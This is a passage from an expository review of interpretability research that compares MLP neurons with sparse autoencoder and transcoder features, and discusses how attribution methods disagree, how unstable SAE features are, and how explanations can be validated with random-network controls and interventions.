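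These results are strong evidence that neuron circuits can be sparse and that some neurons have a clear causal role. They are weaker evidence on whether neurons are describable, since the researchers set aside more than 200 of the 257. Subject-verb agreement is also a simple behaviour, and the comparison was with SAEs, which may not be the best learned alternative for studying MLP blocks.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives a reason to think that transcoders are better than SAEs for this purpose. It describes a model built so that only a few neurons contribute to each MLP output. The correct answer is therefore known, and a good method should recover those neurons' output vectors. On average, the transcoder's directions had a 52.6% higher cosine similarity to the true vectors than the SAE's directions did.

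### A second look at the classic examples

Circuits of neurons can be sparse even if superposition is common. Cammarata went further in October 2026, arguing that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the evidence for superposition.

The main example was a circuit that Cammarata and Olah found in GoogLeNet in 2019. A car detector in one layer seemed to spread into several dog detectors in the next. They concluded that the network was storing the car concept across neurons that were mostly unused when no dog was present, so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses this combination and knows of no other published circuit that shows the same thing.

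Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually extends its role to related things. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who looked only at the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated roles.

The more important evidence comes from retraining GoogLeNet. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. With newer architectural improvements, and no change in size or training data, Cammarata found 99 to 100% of them easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and neurons in the small versions covered broader categories. For example, a small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one might have a neuron for each kind.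 If having too few neurons led to superposition, neurons in the small versions should have combined unrelated concepts instead.

These predictions differ, and the result counts against superposition in these networks. That result may not hold for language models, which have to represent far more than the 1,000 classes of an image classifier. The experiments with human participants on ResNet-50 also fit poorly with the idea that better architecture solves the problem. ResNet-50 has shortcuts that help deep layers learn, but participants still found its learned directions easier to recognize than its neurons.

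Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of a language model's neurons have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. The estimate depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. For example, the 90% figure will fall if "iy" and "do it yourself" count as two jobs. Auditors may also invent a connection between a neuron's meanings after seeing them, since people can link almost any two concepts. One check would be to test whether people rate pairs of meanings from real neurons as more closely related than random pairs when they don't know which are which.

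*NeuronScope* (2026) starts from the opposite assumption, that polysemantic neurons are widespread, and uses several AI agents to sort each neuron's activations into separate groups by meaning. The disagreement between the two views may be more about how to count the results than about what activates a neuron.

### Removing weak activations and testing descriptions

Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues published a more systematic study in November 2026. They examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. On every token, the researchers kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's prediction error, or loss, by only 2.9%.

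For each neuron's strong activations, the researchers then traced which earlier neurons drove them and which later ones used the output, and grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. This analysis tests whether a neuron plays the same part in the computation each time it activates strongly, rather than whether the texts that activate it look alike.

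To test whether neurons are predictable, the researchers had AI agents write descriptions and tried them in three ways:

- Detection: a model that had only the description judged whether a passage would activate the neuron. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Simulation: a model predicted the neuron's activation on each token, and the researchers put these predictions in place of the real activations. This undid 73% of the damage from silencing the neuron, relative to the most that could be undone.
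- Writing new text: the descriptions helped a model write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is the easiest to pass because a description such as "places in Colorado" would separate Colorado texts from random ones even if the neuron responded to only some places in Colorado. A harder version would use texts that fit the description but don't activate the neuron. The simulation test is more informative because it measures whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses from the neuron, but it covers only strong activations.

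That limit affects most of the evidence for neurons. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and they acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. The rater in 2023 saw examples from the whole range, so that year's low scores don't necessarily conflict with the high scores from 2026.

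#### Does the result hold for other models?

The 2.9% figure comes from one model. The 23 models that inneratom-ai tested with the same limit included 17 dense ones, which have no experts. The pattern in Gemma 3, where larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, also held in the other three dense families:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
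|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The families span very different size ranges, which accounts for much of the variation in the last column. The falling share supports Tigges and colleagues' finding that neurons are sparse.

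inneratom-ai also found that the original experiment left out some neurons. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Counting its neurons raises the share that stayed from about 8% to about 18%. A better selection, which ranks all the neurons together, needs 12%.

The router may also make neurons look more specialized than they are. If an expert receives only tokens from computer code, all its neurons will seem to respond only to code. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This check has not been done on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the result could be different because its router depends much less on which token it receives.

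#### Does it hold for other texts?

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a more general objection. Researchers want to understand models partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so descriptions that work on ordinary text may not be enough. The post suggests testing them on jailbreaks, nonsense, system prompts, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes a simple standard: an explanation should help someone predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt would.

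The post has no experiments of its own, but the concern is reasonable. A 2.9% rise in loss is an average over many tokens, so the model could do much worse on rare ones. The same concern applies to learned features, which researchers also train and describe using a particular collection of text.

### What a neuron adds to the output

In the same month, Shone and Dunlap studied neurons' outputs, because a neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still have a consistent effect, as the Llama neuron that promotes "John" does. They used the Jacobian lens to translate output vectors into words and estimate how often a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once. This happened in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

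The figure is much lower than older estimates of polysemanticity suggest, partly because it measures something else. It doesn't mean that 99% of neurons respond to only one concept. The lens could also miss a second contribution that can't be expressed as a single token.

Two other results answer common objections to using neurons as the basic unit. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network, which makes it much easier to compare early neurons with late ones. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

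This helps to reconcile their results with those of Chen and colleagues. If many neurons each contribute part of a fact, silencing one of them will have little effect, but silencing a feature that combines their contributions will have a large one. The feature may therefore be preferable for someone who wants a single unit to erase, though studying the neurons may be more informative about which associations the model used.

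### Neurons and transcoders on the same model

Studies that test only neurons or only features can't show which is better, because their tests and standards differ. Patel and colleagues compared the two directly, using their 100 prompts about capitals. They built two sets of attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B, one from transcoder features and one from MLP neurons, and used the same automatic pipeline to describe the units and group them into supernodes. To make the comparison fair, they described the neurons' positive and negative activations separately.

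| Average per graph | Transcoder features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Units in the graph | 44.6 | 148.1 |
| Units placed in a supernode | 26.8 | 32.1 |
| Share placed in a supernode | 60.2% | 21.6% |

Patel and colleagues suggest that many neurons do not represent a clean concept. They also show neuron graphs that lack an important step. On a question about the capital of the state containing Burlington, the transcoder graph had a supernode for Vermont and the neuron graph did not. For Wilmington, in Delaware, the transcoder graph had supernodes for Philadelphia and New Jersey that the neuron graph lacked.

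The difference in shares is hard to interpret. The researchers kept about three times as many neurons so that a similar number would end up in supernodes, and the lower-ranked ones may be less relevant to the prompt. The pipeline also leaves out units it classifies as irrelevant, so an ungrouped neuron may still be meaningful. The missing Vermont supernode is more worrying, but it is one example, and Arora and colleagues did find Texas neurons in a larger model. These results suggest that this pipeline works better with transcoder features than with neurons in Gemma-2-2B.

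Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski compared the two kinds of unit on a wider range of tests in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They counted each neuron as two units, one for positive activations and one for negative, and kept only the strongest in each layer.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Rebuilding the MLP block's output | Transcoders were more accurate |
| Preserving the model's next-token predictions | Neurons did better, after training of a small correction |
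| Detecting concepts in 113 classification tasks | Neurons did as well or better for all eight transcoders tested |
| Responding to a specific two-word phrase | Features succeeded for 75.6% of 1,500 phrases, neurons for almost none |
| Clarity of the strongest activations | About equal |
| Clarity across the range of activations | Transcoders did better |

The first two results show why reconstruction error can be a poor guide. A transcoder may use much of its capacity for details of the MLP output that hardly affect the model's predictions. But without the correction, a linear map applied to the remaining neurons' output, the neurons did badly on both tests.

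The two-word phrases are the clearest case for learned features over neurons. Each phrase is rare, and a dictionary can include features for many of them. The gap between neurons and learned features may narrow in newer models, since neurons in the mixture-of-experts model Gemma 4 26B A4B matched 20.1% of the phrases.

#### When a feature is a neuron

The choice sometimes matters less because a learned feature can closely match a single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder features whose input and output directions both closely match those of one neuron, which they called neuron features. Across 13 published transcoders, these made up a small part of most dictionaries but often around half of all feature activations in late layers. In the late layers of the largest Gemma 3 model, they were 37.1% of the features and 82.8% of the activations. They were much rarer in early layers.

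In one layer of a smaller Gemma 3 model, a neuron feature was typically active about a third as often as its neuron. The transcoder seems to have learned the neuron's strong activations and dropped many of the weak ones, which is roughly what Tigges and colleagues did by hand.

Neuron features were also more stable across training runs. When the researchers trained a transcoder of about 32,000 features twice, about 94% of the neuron features in one run had a close match in the other, compared with about 9% of the remaining features. This suggests that the remaining features depend more on the training run and less on how the MLP block is organized. They can still be useful, since many of them represent recognizable concepts.

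In late layers, a researcher who uses transcoder features is often already studying neurons. The choice between neurons and features matters more in early layers and for very specific concepts, where the published transcoders contain features that no neuron closely matches.

### Readable units and complex behaviour

Accurate descriptions of every neuron might still not explain what the model is doing. Similarly, the supernodes in Patel and colleagues' graphs were coherent but did not reveal the steps of addition. Those graphs used transcoder features, and switching to neurons would not fix the problem if the descriptions still came from ordinary text.

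There would also be too many descriptions to read. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for one token, and reading their descriptions at five seconds each would take nearly 400 hours. Learned features give a shorter list but lose some accuracy.

Arora and colleagues built ADAG because they had the same problem on a smaller scale. A reasonably complete circuit still had too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. ADAG and the method of Shafran and colleagues both start with neurons and combine them into groups for a person to interpret.

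## Whether the methods agree, and what tests their results

A group of neurons can be easy to interpret, and the interpretation can still be wrong. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* ends with two doubts about its displays. The first is whether a unit keeps the same meaning across images, as every semantic dictionary requires. The second is whether attribution is reliable, since other researchers had found faults in several attribution methods by 2018. Olah and colleagues thought a unit could be worth treating as a detector even if it was an imperfect one.

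An obvious check is to compare results, either from two methods on the same network or from the same method run twice.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two attribution methods score four channels for the label "Labrador retriever". The ranks go by size, ignoring the sign:

| Channel | Method A | Rank | Method B | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ear | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Snout | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
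| Fur | −3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Grass | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists what they count as disagreement and turned the answers into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ items that both methods include. With $k = 3$, both lists include the ear and the fur, so feature agreement is 2/3. Rank agreement counts only the items with the same rank in both lists, and sign agreement counts only those with the same sign. Only the ear meets either condition, so both measures are 1/3. A user would probably care most about the fur, which lowers the score according to one method and raises it according to the other.

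Spearman's rank correlation compares the full rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between an item's two ranks and $n$ is the number of items, then:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give −1. The example gives 1 − 36/60, or 0.4. Studies that compare sets of neurons or features often use the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of items the sets share divided by the number in at least one of them. For the two top-three lists, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5.

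Overlap depends on how long the lists are. If two people each pick five items out of seven at random, they will share 71% of their picks on average. Rank correlation has a different problem, because tiny differences in score can change the ranks. Suppose two methods score the same four items, one giving 10, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and the other 10, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3. Both give one item a high score and the other three very low scores, yet the rank correlation is only 0.2. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which uses the scores themselves, is above 0.99. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) points out this problem with ranks, recommends Pearson correlation instead, and found higher agreement with it on every dataset and model tested. But a few large scores can dominate the Pearson correlation, so it may hide disagreement about the other items.

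### Attribution methods on the same prediction

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods. LIME and KernelSHAP change the input many times and fit a simple model to the results. The other four use gradients: the plain gradient, the input times the gradient, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

On records of criminal defendants with seven features each, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and input times gradient agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. This makes sense because the first pair measures how steeply the output changes with each feature, while the second also takes into account how large the feature is. Agreement was much worse on news articles, where for most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words had the same rank in both lists.

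For images, agreement ranged from a rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP to 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. LIME and KernelSHAP scored regions of the image, while the other two scored single pixels, so Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may depend on granularity. That would fit Olah and colleagues' impression that attribution is more consistent for high-level features than for pixels. But it is weak support, because the two pairs differed in method as well as in the size of the unit they scored.

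Of the 25 data scientists, 21 had often run into disagreements like these at work. In a second study, practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Agreement can be higher for the internal parts of a language model. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) scored the rows of a model's weight matrices. Each row produces one number in a layer's output. When three attribution methods each selected 30% of the rows, the average Jaccard overlap between methods was about 0.63 to 0.68 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Random selections of that size would overlap by about 0.18. However, one of the three methods was a consensus of the other two, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients. Two of the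 three comparisons are therefore between a method and a ranking partly based on it, which raises the average.

### Methods that answer different questions

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey argue that the question of which attribution is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which assumptions the user prefers. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, make a similar argument about claims that a model's explanations are stable.

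They trained three image classifiers on chest X-rays and compared each model's heatmaps before and after fine-tuning, using only the 2,430 images that all three models classified correctly both times. They drew the heatmaps with two related methods. LayerCAM weights each position of a channel separately, while Grad-CAM++ gives the whole channel one weight. The scores are the overlap between the highlighted areas before and after:

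| Model | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 has the most stable explanations according to LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 according to Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal, but only the top two models change places, since ResNet50V2 comes last under both methods. They recommend that researchers say which method a claim of stability is based on, but don't ask for the methods to agree. The swap is enough to support this recommendation.

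#### The impossibility result

A user who picks one method and understands its assumptions can still draw the wrong conclusion from its scores. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input gets the attribution it would get on its own. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could be switched on.

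One input is enough to show the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 1, and take two models:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 4x & \text{if } x \le 0.5 \\ 3 - 2x & \text{if } x > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so any complete method gives the input an attribution of 1 in both models. But raising the input slightly above 1 raises $f$ and lowers $g$, and a reader cannot tell from the attribution alone which will happen.

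Bilodeau and colleagues show that this ambiguity is general. For model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, no way of interpreting such scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the output responds to a feature near the actual input. A positive score doesn't imply that increasing the feature will increase the output, and a zero score doesn't imply that the feature is irrelevant. This is a worst-case result, so the scores could still be informative for a particular network, but the methods also failed in experiments on eight standard datasets.

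The plain gradient would tell $f$ and $g$ apart, since it is 1 for $f$ and −2 for $g$, but it is reliable only for very small changes. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out, then changing the feature many times and recording the output. For hidden units, this means intervening on them.

### Features that recur when an SAE is retrained

Learned features raise another doubt about stable meaning, because retraining the dictionary may produce different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. Since SAE features have no fixed order, they paired each feature in one SAE with one in the other using an algorithm that maximizes the average cosine similarity. They counted a feature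 as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

Separate training runs of an SAE with about 32,000 features on the small model Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. For an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was only 30%. Even across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in no other run. The overlap was smaller for larger dictionaries and grew with longer training. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty were more consistent than top-k SAEs, which partly explains why earlier studies of smaller L1 dictionaries reported more than 90% agreement.

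Features found in only one run had lower description scores on average, but some were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1, yet its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only about 0.10. A good description therefore doesn't guarantee that another run would find the same feature.

#### What the unstable features have in common

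In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, with 16,384 features each, on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature recurred across them. On average, a feature from one SAE had a close match in about 75% of the others, but most features recurred in either almost every SAE or almost none.

The unstable features had much less effect on the model. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. To allow for this difference, the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, but removing the unstable ones still had a much smaller effect on both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Automatic descriptions of unstable features more often mentioned fragments of words, while those of stable features more often mentioned phrases. GPT-5 classified features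 as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with 88% accuracy.

Unstable features are not just noise. As a group, they occupy much the same region of activation space in every run, although the individual directions differ. Suppose the region has three dimensions and one SAE learns a direction along each axis, while another learns

$$\tfrac13(-1, 2, 2), \qquad \tfrac13(2, -1, 2), \qquad \tfrac13(2, 2, -1).$$

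These three directions also have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so both sets span the same space. But no direction in one set has a similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so no feature recurs by the usual threshold of 0.7. In a case like this, a researcher could still trust a claim about the region but not one about a single feature in it.

The same question arises for neurons only if someone retrains the whole model, because a given model's neurons are fixed. This is one practical reason to prefer neurons.

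### Sets of features on related inputs

Even within one SAE, the features active on a word can change greatly depending on the surrounding words. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) put nouns in sentences such as "This is a shovel", then inserted up to five adjectives. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so they expected the features active on "shovel" to stay active and features for "yellow" to become active too.

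They measured the share of the noun's original features that disappeared. If 50 features are active on "shovel" and 35 of them are still active in "yellow shovel", the loss is 15/50, or 30%. Across 200 nouns, the loss was typically between 20% and 60%, and it grew with the number of adjectives. The results were broadly similar for models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. (Top-k SAEs fail this test by design, since a new feature can become active only if another one drops out.)

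Matryoshka SAEs, which greatly reduce absorption, showed much the same pattern, so the losses don't seem to come mainly from absorption, where a specific "yellow shovel" feature replaces the general one. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active in an earlier layer, so the model may already have used them.

The result shows that a user can't treat the list of active features as a checklist of an object's properties, so a missing "shovel" feature is weak evidence that the model has stopped representing a shovel. It doesn't show that individual features changed their meaning. The measure also treats all losses alike, whether a feature was strongly active or barely above its threshold. And the model might represent a yellow shovel differently from a shovel, in which case the SAE would be correctly showing a change.

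### From concept to unit and back

Some tools start with a concept and look for a unit, while others start with a unit and look for a description. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two searches can disagree.

An SAE feature might be active on 90 out of 100 tiger pictures and on 300 pictures of cars. If no other feature is active on as many tiger pictures, a search for the feature that best covers tigers will find this one. Someone who starts with the feature and looks at what activates it will call it a car feature. Both searches worked correctly, but the first measured the share of tiger pictures that activate the feature, while the second measured the share of the feature's activations that come from tiger pictures.

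The mismatch is common in practice. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, using concepts defined by how a token begins, such as "s" and "st". For each concept, they took the most selective feature that was active on at least 70% of its tokens, then looked for the concept that best matched that feature. Only 0.3% of the concepts were the best match for the feature chosen for them. The feature for "b" also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", so its meaning may be closer to a "b" near the start of the token.

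Spelling is an unusual test case, and many of these concepts overlap by definition, so someone looking for one can easily find a neighbouring one instead. Still, anyone who finds a feature by searching for a concept should check what else activates it.

### Why agreement is not proof

Two methods can agree because they make the same mistake. Input times gradient and integrated gradients were one of the most consistent pairs in the comparison by Krishna and colleagues. With a black image as the baseline, both give a blackbird's black feathers a score of zero, even if the model relied on them.

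*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) also proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them. The resulting explanations may be more convenient, but the training rewards agreement whether or not the explanations are correct.

The most striking evidence comes from untrained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. It tested so many small regions that some passed by chance, and it did not correct for this.

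Earlier studies that the paper reviews found that some saliency maps still look plausible when the network's weights are randomized, and that SAEs find seemingly interpretable features in transformers with random weights. Methods for finding circuits can also produce explanations of random networks. A random network still turns different inputs into different activations, so these methods have patterns to describe even though training has not given the network any mechanism for the task.

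#### Comparing with random networks

The remedy is to run the same method on randomized copies of the network and see whether the real one does better. Let $T$ be any score of how good the explanation is, such as a probe's accuracy. With $B$ randomized copies, the estimated chance of a score this good from a random network is:

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{real}}\}}{B + 1}$$

If none of 20 copies matches the real score, $\hat p$ is 1/21, or 0.048. If three do, it is 4/21, or 0.19, which is not convincing.

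*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to BERT, an older language model. Linear probes classified film reviews as positive or negative from the average activations in each layer. They did much better than guessing in every layer, but the results were not significantly better than with 100 randomized copies of the model in any layer, although there was a clear upward trend in the later layers. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, passed the test only in the middle layers.

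The other layers may still contain the information. A randomized network preserves much information about which words are in the text, and those words alone reveal much about sentiment and grammar. The test shows that the probe's accuracy on these layers is not evidence of anything BERT learned to compute there.

The choice of control also determines what a test can rule out. A neuron in a random network could pass ConceptTracer's shuffled-label test because its activation still depends on the patient's record. Randomizing a single block instead of the whole network tests whether that block contributes anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats beating a random network as a minimal check, because a method can pass it and still give the wrong explanation of a trained network.

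### Testing by intervention

If an explanation implies that a unit causes some output, a researcher can change the unit and see whether the output changes. This measures the effect directly, avoiding the main weakness of attribution, which only estimates it. The meaning of the result depends on how the unit is changed.

Removing a unit tests whether the output depends on it. If the output changes, the unit mattered on that input, at least indirectly. If nothing changes, the unit may be irrelevant, or another part of the network may have taken over its role. Suppose an output is the larger of two activations, $y = \max(a, b)$, and both are 1. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, so each looks useless when tested alone, but removing both lowers it to 0. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites evidence of such backups in language models, where later components compensate for removed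 ones. Testing every pair would reveal backups of this simple kind, but a single layer of Qwen3-8B has about 75 million pairs of neurons.

The same example shows why a successful test may not identify a unique explanation. A circuit containing only $a$ reproduces the output perfectly, and so does one containing only $b$. Neither can be made smaller, so preferring simpler circuits doesn't help choose between them. Studies of very small networks, where researchers could check every possible circuit, found many incompatible explanations that all fit. In such cases, the paper recommends reporting all of them rather than whichever one the method happened to return.

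Amplifying a unit, as in the swap from Austin to Sacramento, shows that it can produce a behaviour but not that it normally does. Replacing an activation with its value from another prompt keeps that activation realistic and tests a more specific claim. Replacing Texas values with California ones, for example, should change the answer to Sacramento, not just make Austin less likely. This method can still mislead when researchers replace only one direction within a layer's activations, because the new combination may activate a pathway that the model does not normally use.

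Interventions need random controls as well. A suitable control changes the same number of units in the same layers, by similar amounts. Birardi and Paulo's controls showed that damage to the original answer is poor evidence for a label. A specific change that the researcher predicted is much better evidence.

### Predicting new inputs

An explanation should also hold for inputs that were not used to write it. Scoring explanations on new texts identifies those that only list what the original examples had in common.

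A test is more demanding when its inputs differ more from the original ones. Zhang and colleagues' rule for the "b" feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary. The held-out tokens came from the same collection as the original ones, so they contained too few of the cases where the rule was wrong.

A more complete test of what a unit does than predicting its activations is to predict the result of intervening on the unit in new prompts, then compare the prediction with what happens and with the results for random units. Fixing the prediction and the measure of success in advance also helps. The failed test in *HiPACE* was preregistered, so readers know that the measure that later succeeded was a second attempt.

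*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, which aims to come up with hypotheses, from such tests. It also exempts studies of what people understand from a display, though a display that people understand well may still be wrong about the network.
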